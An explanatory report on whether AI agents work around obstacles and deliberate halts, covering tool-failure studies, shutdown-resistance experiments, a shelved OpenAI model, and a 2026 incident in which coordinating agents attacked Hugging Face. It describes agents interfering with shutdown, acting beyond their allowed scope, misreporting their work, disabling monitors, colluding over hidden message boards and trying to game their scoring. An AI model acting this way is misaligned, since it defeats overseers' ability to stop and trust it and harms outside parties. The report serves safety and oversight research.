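The neutrality score measures how evenly an agent chooses between a short and a long life, but it doesn't measure whether the agent would accept a loss to delay its shutdown, which is what matters for shutdown. Cullen and colleagues rely on earlier theoretical work, including Thornley's, for the claim that neutral agents would allow shutdown, and they call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

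## Do current AI agents work around obstacles and halts?

AI agents often run into obstacles in ordinary work, such as a server timeout, a missing file, or a form that a website rejects. Some agents find another way to finish, others repeat the failed step, and the same agent can do either. Responses to deliberate halts vary just as widely. In tests, some models have never interfered with a shutdown, others have done so in most runs, and for several the result depends on a few words in their instructions.

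### When a tool breaks

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks that required a series of software tools, and made some of the tools fail. If a fault was temporary, a second try would work. If it was permanent, the agent had to use a different tool or, if there wasn't one, stop. The failing tools returned either an error message or a wrong answer in the right format, such as a negative number of items in stock.

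| Average recovery rate | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns an error message | 81% | 38% |
| The tool returns a wrong answer | 28% | 18% |

The agents were good at retrying but much worse at switching to another approach. They did worst when a tool failed without any sign of failure, since an agent that trusts a wrong answer has no reason to try something else. These figures come from runs in which the prompt warned about tool failures and suggested ways to recover. On tasks with a temporary, visible fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% with that warning and 49% without it.

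Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a success rate about 18 percentage points higher on undisturbed tasks, but a recovery rate only 5 points higher. Six models are weak evidence of a trend, but the gap suggests that skill at a task and skill at getting around obstacles don't necessarily improve together.

Agents often correct their own mistakes too. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made on websites and in desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. The median recovery took two or three steps, but the longest took 78.

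In 172 cases the agent recovered without any visible sign that it had noticed the error. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then ends the loop by picking the product that fits the budget.

After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what worked. If so, an obstacle may delay an agent less the second time. But agents may simply find some types of error easier than others, in which case they would recover from more of the later errors of those types even without reusing what worked.

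### Stuck on the same step

Other agents repeat actions that have just failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs. In one run it tried to give up, got no response from the system, and kept repeating that it was giving up.

Weaker models seem especially prone to this. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, a small Qwen model averaged more than 16 tool calls per task and got 23% of the answers right, while GPT-5 averaged between three and four calls and got 41% right.

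Agents repeat failed calls partly because language models tend to copy text they have already seen. Gumaan (2026) measured this in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six very small models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible calls, the models assigned a probability of 0.06 to the faulty one before trying it and 0.54 once the record showed that it had failed. Most of this increase came from the call's text being in the record, regardless of the result recorded.

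Telling the models not to repeat the failed call didn't help. Deleting the failed call made repetition worse, because it put the models back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the effect.

Larger models can make the opposite mistake and fail to retry when they should. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested models on a temporary fault, where repeating the call was correct. Of the six models tested with 7 to 35 billion parameters, five retried in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never retried. Adding a new message after the failed call, with a note about the error and what to do next, raised success by 10 to 14 points on ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, but made no measurable difference on another benchmark. The program that passes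 errors to the model therefore partly determines whether an agent retries, takes a detour or stops.

That program can also contain a loop of its own. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of the code of 6,549 agent projects, which found potentially endless loops in 47, or fewer than 1%. Many of these loops would keep asking a model for an answer until it passed some check, with no limit on attempts. A scan of this kind finds only the patterns its designers thought to include, so it may have missed others.

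A limit on the number of steps will stop an agent that is stuck on one call. Such an agent keeps going without speeding up, like the two agents that kept answering each other's messages. Zhu and colleagues stopped every run after 25 steps. The same limit is much less effective against an agent that finds a workaround on the third step.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The largest study of whether agents work around halts is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research. It covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In the basic test, a model solves a short series of arithmetic problems on a test computer and submits all its answers at the end. Partway through, the model receives a warning that asking for the next problem will shut the machine down. It can accept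 this and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

The team varied the instructions about shutdown. Some prompts gave none. Others told the model to allow shutdown, or to allow it even if the task was unfinished, and the strongest put allowing shutdown above every other instruction. The team also moved the instruction between the user's message and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to carry more weight.

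Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all interfered with the shutdown in some trials. The highest interference rate was 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%), despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

In Palisade's first published results, from July 2025, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 never resisted shutdown, whether or not the prompt told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. Grok 4 resisted in later experiments, so compliance in one model doesn't guarantee compliance in its successor, although those experiments also used different prompts.

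### Unclear instructions or self-preservation?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test and attributed the resistance to unclear instructions. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro often tried to work out whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown took priority, and it sometimes treated the shutdown as possibly part of the puzzle. When the team stated explicitly that shutdown took priority, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. Under the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in about 500 runs each.

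The DeepMind team then told the models that the machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace them, and the models still complied. They also complied under the original, less clear instructions when the shutdown came only after they had finished the task.

Two later tests suggest the same conclusion. A participant in a BlueDot AI safety course repeated the experiment on o4-mini with both teams' instructions, in a one-week project that BlueDot published. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* reports that the Chinese organisation Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026.

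| Model | Tested by | Resistance with weaker instructions | Resistance with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 16%, when told to comply with a shutdown | 0%, when told that shutdown comes first |
| o4-mini | BlueDot participant | 15%, when told to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished | 0%, with DeepMind's wording |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Fangcun AI | 39%, when only warned of the shutdown | 2.56%, when told to allow it |

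The rows aren't directly comparable. DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as resistance, including an attempt to save work first, whereas only interference with the shutdown counted in the other two tests.

DeepMind's results rule out a self-preservation drive strong enough to override every instruction, at least for these models in this test, but they don't rule out a weak one. The models' compliance after finishing the task also suggests that they were mainly protecting the task.

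Palisade's results show that a clear instruction to allow shutdown isn't always enough. o4-mini resisted in 23% of Palisade's runs when the system prompt told it to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", an instruction that is unambiguous to a human reader. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own test and found that they worked less well than the team's own prompts. Both teams can be right, because some wordings remove the resistance while others that look just as clear don't, and an operator can't tell which is which by reading them.

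The best evidence for self-preservation comes from a Palisade prompt warning the model that it would never run again after the shutdown. Every model the team tested with this prompt resisted shutdown more. But the warning was unrealistic, and the models may have been acting out a role that the prompt seemed to call for. DeepMind's warning about wiping and replacement did not increase resistance when the instructions gave shutdown priority.

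### Does the motive matter to an operator?

An agent that blocks a shutdown does the same harm afterward whether it misread its instructions or was protecting itself. An operator who needs the halt to work should look first at how often it fails, and a test with no failures doesn't prove that the rate is zero. A model that resisted 3% of the time would still show no resistance in about one of every 20 sets of 100 runs, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. The BlueDot result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and DeepMind's 1,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, an operator who halted 10,000 agents could still see 30 failures, even if real work resembled the test.

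Knowing an agent's motive for resisting a halt helps in choosing a remedy. Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding, but they would be a weak defence against an agent that valued its own survival. The motive also helps predict when an agent will resist again. An agent that resists to finish its task should be easy to stop between tasks, whereas one that wanted to keep running might resist at any time.

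Instructions are even less reliable in emergencies, because operators don't usually know in advance that they will need to stop an agent, so they may not have mentioned shutdown in the prompt. In that case, the relevant figure for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be closer to 39% than to 2.56%. Fangcun AI found that the model followed explicit orders to allow shutdown more reliably than earlier DeepSeek models did. But in another of its tests, the model shut down a program that a different agent was using in order to free up memory, although it had been instructed to leave that program alone.

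An agent can also prepare for a halt without resisting it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), describes a case OpenAI disclosed. An internal model working as a research assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key. After getting the key, it moved itself to the new system.

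The model was compensating for the shutdown, but it told people about the interruption, and nobody had ordered the shutdown as a way to stop its work. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't consider the behaviour misaligned, but said that a model that plans for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers want agents that get past a broken tool but stop at a limit someone has set on purpose. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, partly because the model was poor at telling the two apart. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. But it also carried on without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be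 unsafe.

The other reason was that the model didn't always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. She also said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI did not cite resistance to shutdown as a reason for shelving the model.

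Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra found a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they attacked software suppliers outside the task's scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra noted that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

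AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have realised that the scenario wasn't real, so the released product may do this at a different rate. The results still show that a more capable model can be worse at keeping to a limit, even one written into its instructions.

Less public evidence exists on how the newest models respond to shutdown itself. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on respecting warnings and automatic reviews, but none devoted to shutdown. According to the system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An operator who relies on those reports may never learn that the agent met an obstacle.

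GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any shutdown test harder to interpret. A model might comply because it detects that it is being observed, or resist because it treats the shutdown as a puzzle, as Gemini sometimes did.

OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had disabled or weakened monitoring tools during coding work. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* quotes the company as having no "satisfying explanation".

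One response is to build a halt that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards that include a control in the system that runs the models, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises the safeguards in Chinese.

Someone still has to give the order to stop an AI system. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the restrictions on its internet access during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster off switch would have saved little of it.

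## Can a population of AI agents be halted like a market?

An exchange can halt a market because every trade has to pass through it. Investors can keep planning during the halt, but they can't sell shares there until trading resumes. AI agents have no such bottleneck unless somebody builds one. They can run on thousands of computers, pass messages through any service they share, and act on other people's websites. Researchers have still proposed ways to halt them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company, which gives some idea of what those halts would have to deal with.

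### Breakers for an agent economy

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for large groups of agents. They think very capable AI may first appear as a network of specialised agents passing work to one another. They would put such agents in an artificial market, separate from the open internet, with rules designed to keep them safe.

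The breakers would monitor for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the resources, and a jump in how fast agents create new tools. The response could range from slowing a few agents to pausing the whole market. The table includes some closely related emergency controls from the same proposal.

| Step | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Slow some agents or one part of the market | Raises their transaction costs or limits their requests |
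| Isolate agents | Quarantines them and caps their resources |
| Remove risky options | Switches off functions such as tools for self-modification |
| Pause the market | Stops all non-essential activity |

After a halt, full activity would resume only once the problem had been analyzed, classified and, if necessary, contained. Most US trading halts, by contrast, end on schedule whether or not anyone understands why prices fell. Tomašev and colleagues' section on circuit breakers gives no numbers for the thresholds, and China's four days with a market-wide breaker show how much the choice of thresholds can matter.

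Slowing a loop delays its growth but doesn't stop it. Suppose each message between agents prompts two more a minute later. After 30 minutes, a single message has led to a round of about a billion. If the operator allows only one round every ten minutes, the same half hour ends with a round of eight. But each message still prompts two more, so the loop reaches a billion after five hours unless someone uses the extra time to intervene in another way.

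Higher transaction costs can lower the gain of a runaway loop by making some messages not worth sending. These costs should work well against idle chatter between agents. They will work less well against an agent that expects a message to help it finish a valuable task, since it has a reason to send the message anyway.

Some of these steps already exist in commercial products. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. The company says the halt works even if an agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the company controls, but the OpenAI agents found other people's credentials on the internet and used them.

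Tomašev and colleagues warn that a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions, though they don't assume that agents will ignore the circuit breakers. They also want overseers to be able to stop every task that an agent has handed to others, because stopping the agent alone would leave its helpers running. Automated overseers might also need the power to stop agents, because people could be too slow.

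One proposal is to hide the details of monitoring and oversight from agents so that they can't game the system. This is a fairly weak defence, because agents can discover a threshold by crossing it and then tell each other. It can also backfire, as the SEC feared unpublished thresholds for money-market gates would.

### Who can order the halt

The Australian government funded a report from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, that deals with a different problem. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort groups of agents by how much governance they have in common. Their three settings also suggest who could order a general halt:

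| Setting | Who governs the agents | Who could halt all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | That organisation |
| Several organisations share an environment | Each of them, under agreed rules | Whoever the rules give that power |
| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority | Nobody |

US share trading belongs in the middle row. The exchanges compete, but they follow common rules on halts. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture on its own in 2010, the price kept falling elsewhere. An agent market like the one Google DeepMind's researchers have in mind could fit either of the first two rows, but agents that left it for the open internet would be in the third.

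Reid and colleagues also treat agents as active. The failures they consider include agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages to each other, and populations of agents that copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure. They worry that oversight will become overloaded before people can intervene.

Having the authority to halt a population of agents is a separate problem from how the agents react to the halt. A company may have every right to stop its own agents and still fail because they work around the halt. Agents on the open internet might all stop immediately if asked, but nobody is in a position to ask all of them.

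### Stopping an agent without stopping the result

Halting one agent can leave the result unchanged, even if that agent fully accepts the halt, because other agents may adjust. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Orseau and Armstrong had asked how a single robot can learn without being influenced by interruptions. When there are several robots, one can also learn from another's interruptions.

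Suppose two warehouse robots can reach the shelves by a short corridor or a longer route. Robot B gets a reward of 1 in the corridor if it is alone there, 0 if robot A is there too, and 0.6 on the longer route. Robot A always uses the corridor, so B does best on the longer route. But during training, operators hold A at its dock in 80% of runs. B then averages 0.8 in the corridor and learns to go that way. When the operators stop interrupting A, the two robots block each other, even though nobody ever interrupted B.

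If B can observe where A is, it can learn that the corridor is worth 1 when A is absent and 0 when A is present, and the interruptions needn't mislead it. El Mhamdi and colleagues found conditions that make learning safe for robots that observe each other's actions. Those conditions aren't enough for robots that see only their own results, but such robots can still learn safely if they can detect interruptions and exclude the affected experience from their learning.

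A result can also continue because software replaces the workers that stop. Many large computer systems use orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, to keep a chosen number of workers running. If an operator requests ten workers and one crashes, the software starts another. It does the same when somebody deletes a worker on purpose, because it only compares the number running with the number requested. This is compensation, even though no worker is trying to survive. To stop the work, the operator has to set the requested number to zero.

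Competition can replace whole companies in much the same way. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes companies that hand more and more decisions to AI because it makes them more competitive. If one company stops, others take over its work, so the economy ends up in much the same place whichever companies take part. This can happen even if the competitors share no goal and none of them wants the overall outcome. The argument is strongest where rivals can take over quickly and no rule binds them all. Halting every competitor would remove the reward for carrying on, but it would need the kind of common authority that Reid and colleagues find missing on the open internet.

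### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to do this. It gave each agent a task from a test called ExploitGym and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

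The evidence comes mainly from two investigations, OpenAI's own and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its team included a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 found an improvised message board on a shared internal service and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached its internal systems on 11 July and still had access on 13 July. Fortune (2026), published before the investigations came out, dated the start of the attack to 9 July.

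Several interventions, one apparently accidental, each had a different effect, and no single halt stopped all this. The table draws on METR's account and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert revealed an earlier message board, and staff decided not to stop the test | Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July |
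| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which wiped the board | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board on 8 July |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs ended at the same time | The attack slowed but continued |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | The attack on Hugging Face ended, but agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems |
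| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the test and blocked new runs | Staff removed the agents' accounts and message boards |

METR doesn't know why so many runs ended on 12 July. Those runs included all the agents that METR had identified as central coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, but the loss of the coordinators may not fully explain the drop, because the agents had also failed to find what they were looking for. Other agents were still copying private source code early on 13 July.

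OpenAI took some time to finish shutting down the models. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answers. They hoped to learn from records at Hugging Face how the scoring worked and how to fool it. METR concludes that this was a stronger motive than stealing answers.

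OpenAI's version of the scoring system never made that check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, so their attack on another company was unnecessary. Some agents also ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the outcome.

This weakens the case for hiding oversight from agents. Because these agents were uncertain about a rule, they investigated it and shared what they found. A scoring system differs from a circuit breaker, but agents willing to sacrifice their own tasks to learn how they are scored could do the same to find a circuit breaker's hidden threshold.

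We should be more confident about the number of agents than about their motives. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated or describe their reasoning too charitably. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000.

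### Contagion or pursuit?

In one respect, the attack looks like an epidemic. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found it. If "a few" means three to five, the number of agents doubled roughly every 30 to 55 minutes. After one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. METR found that more than 90% of 533 agents already active on the board soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

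Agents also picked up goals from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't cover an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead.

But stuck agents often found the board by searching the shared service on their own, rather than picking up the behaviour from another agent. Their arrival would make the gain look higher than it was.

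The pattern of which agents joined suggests that they were pursuing a goal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that used more reasoning effort were also more likely to join. If the behaviour had simply spread to any agent that encountered it, we wouldn't expect joining to be so strongly linked to being stuck.

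The attack also involved a lot of trial and error. Fortune reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but the rest were enough to open a way in. Hugging Face said that AI agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster.

The operator's test from the start of this report is to name a result, block it and see whether it comes back. OpenAI blocked the agents' messages and internet access on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had regained both using different methods. That is compensation, but the agents that restored the message board weren't the ones that had lost it, because OpenAI had started new runs in the meantime.

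OpenAI's technical report suggests that training could have preserved the behaviour. The experimental model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, so new agents could repeat the behaviour without any contact with the old ones. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, replacing the stopped ones much as orchestration software replaces a worker, and many of the new agents joined the board.

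The rebuild resembled a circuit breaker that resets before anything has weakened the feedback. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but restarted the test with the same model and the same impossible tasks. Stopping every agent on 5 July would probably not have prevented the attack if OpenAI had then restarted the test the same way.

Something similar happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different experimental model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. So even replacing every agent may not end an incident if the new agents can use what the earlier ones left behind.

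The incident therefore involved both contagion between agents and goal-seeking by individual agents. Stuck agents had a reason to look for a way around their tasks, and the board let them combine their searches. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Cutting off their communication early would have made the attack much less likely, though individual agents would have kept looking for ways to cheat.

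Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others moving private data. Refusals reduce the loop's amplification, as a circuit breaker does. OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which should reduce contagion between agents. It is also rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is impossible, which should make them less likely to keep pursuing a goal they can't reach.

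### Thirty minutes to decide

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the emergency procedure OpenAI introduced after the incident. Automated monitors examine a model's actions, including its written reasoning, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

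This was still the procedure in early September. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, a post on Goryachev's personal blog (2026), says that OpenAI described it to 31 members of Congress in a letter on 2 September. Axios reported the same 30-minute window and noted that OpenAI aimed for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in time, but this makes the process sound more automatic than it was. OpenAI wrote only that it expected staff to pause the activity. It was still working on software to end a test if nobody answered the page.

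The new limits are short compared with the July incident:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the new message board to Hugging Face cutting off access | About 5 days |
| From the first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers | Under 13 hours |
| From OpenAI's alert on 19 July to the start of the shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Target under the new procedure, from detection to a pause | 1 hour |

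On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have prevented a lot of damage. About two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 secrets, including passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems. They then took control of the computers running the test.

An hour's delay at the start of the incident would have mattered less. The number of agents that had found the board was growing two- to fourfold an hour, but it was still very small. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after studying the incident and improving its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring might do worse on unfamiliar behaviour.

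Changing the default may matter more than the number of minutes. On 27 June responders had two weeks to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but they linked the suspicious activity to the test, saw that agents were using a message board, and advised that the test could continue. Under the new procedure, they couldn't have dismissed the alert as false, because the activity was real. If it had counted as severe enough, OpenAI would have expected them to pause the test.

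The 30 minutes start only if a monitor notices something. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring was tested on 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times. It missed 20 of them every time and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic had designed these attacks for the test, and the agents in July were much easier to spot because they wrote openly about what they were doing. Many of them wanted to tamper with the record of their actions to fool the scoring system, but METR found that they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring would be less useful against agents that disguised theirs.

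An hour would also be far too long for a loop as fast as the Slammer worm. If harmful behaviour spread through a population of agents at that speed, the spread would be over before anyone could decide whether the alert was false. Only an automatic halt could stop it in time, and such a halt would sometimes stop harmless work.

The 35-second cut-off OpenAI had by November acts only after somebody orders a stop. When a model got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, staff took far longer to stop the run than the 30 minutes the procedure allows for the most serious cases.

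## Does responsiveness to intervention decide which failures are catastrophic?

The attack on Hugging Face lasted days, but people ended it. It was not a catastrophe, if that word means harm on the scale of a nuclear war or worse. The view that a failure becomes catastrophic when the system responsible works against attempts to stop it explains some possible catastrophes well, but not those in which nothing resists.

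### The case for yes

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a clear version of this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A plane crash or nuclear meltdown may do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and stop from spreading. "But it isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up," Carlsmith writes. An AI system that sought power would try to resist containment, perhaps with more skill than the people containing it.

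Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't defend that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it hard to see why people wouldn't notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

The argument is stronger when people have several chances to intervene. Suppose they get ten attempts to stop a failure, and each has a 50% chance of working. If the failure is passive and the attempts are independent, it survives all ten only about once in a thousand times. If the system compensates, the attempts aren't independent, because whatever made one fail may make the others fail too.

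People also make technology safe by learning from accidents, which is harder when a system can tell it is being tested. Carlsmith points out that penalising an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems might then produce fewer visible warnings, and developers could mistake that for progress.

A system can compensate in this way without a plan. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who simulated evolving digital organisms and tried to limit how fast they copied themselves. After each mutation, Ofria measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying in the test environment and carry on elsewhere. When he varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to use their faster copying only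 some of the time, so some passed the test. A loop that copies itself with variations can come to work around a halt, much as a goal-seeking system does.

Carlsmith's claim is narrower than the question here, because he is writing about unintended behaviour by AI systems and about existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He calls power-seeking the most salient route to that outcome but doesn't say it is the only one. He also grants that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI systems more than nuclear contamination does, because they spread and get harder to contain. In 2021 he put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He thinks people might well correct the problem in time.

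### Where real failures fall

The two properties that separated the robot from the measles outbreak can also sort real failures:

| | Stopped before serious harm | Not stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Compensates | Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved past his test but ran on a computer he could switch off | The agents that attacked Hugging Face, after OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board |
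| Does not compensate | A false missile warning in 1983, which the Soviet officer on duty judged to be wrong | The Slammer worm, which infected almost every vulnerable machine before anyone blocked it |

Every catastrophe belongs in the right-hand column, because nobody stopped it in time. The important comparison is how much more often failures escape a halt when the system compensates. Four cases are too few to measure this, but they show that compensation is neither necessary nor sufficient for escaping a halt. Both failures in the right-hand column did limited harm, so escaping a halt isn't enough to make a failure catastrophic.

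### Too fast to stop

A loop that doubles every D minutes grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during a response that takes T minutes. Moore and colleagues estimated that the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, a 30-minute response would allow about 212 doublings, enough to turn one infected machine into more than 10^63, so the worm would run out of machines to infect long before the response ended. A loop that doubles once a day would grow by only 1.5% in the same 30 minutes.

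| Doubling time | Growth during a 30-minute response | Time for one case to reach half of 75,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | Runs out of targets | About 2 minutes |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 75% | About 10 hours |
| 1 day | 1.5% | About 16 days |

The last column uses the logistic curve, where a loop takes about 16 doublings to grow from one case to half of 75,000. People who want to save half of the targets have that long to notice the loop, decide what to do and act.

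A loop can also take months and still move too fast for people to stop it in time. A disease that doubled every three days would need about 100 days to get from one person to half of humanity, if nothing slowed it down. The first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, and that was exceptionally fast. Carlsmith accepts that an engineered virus could kill nearly everyone, and says this is a good reason never to make one. Such a virus could cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power.

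Whether people can stop a loop can also depend on when they try. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw months before the Slammer worm appeared to exploit it, so owners of vulnerable machines had plenty of time to prevent the infection but almost no time to interrupt it once it started.

The Slammer worm did its harm by overloading networks and carried no destructive instructions. It delayed or cancelled some flights and disrupted cash machines, but most of the infected computers still had their data. An equally fast worm that erased disks would have done far more damage, even without resisting attempts to stop it.

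### A launch that nobody can call back

Some failures don't grow and leave nothing to stop. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had launched in return, they couldn't have called their missiles back. A bomber crew can turn around, but an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and no nuclear power is known to fit its missiles with a way to cancel the flight.

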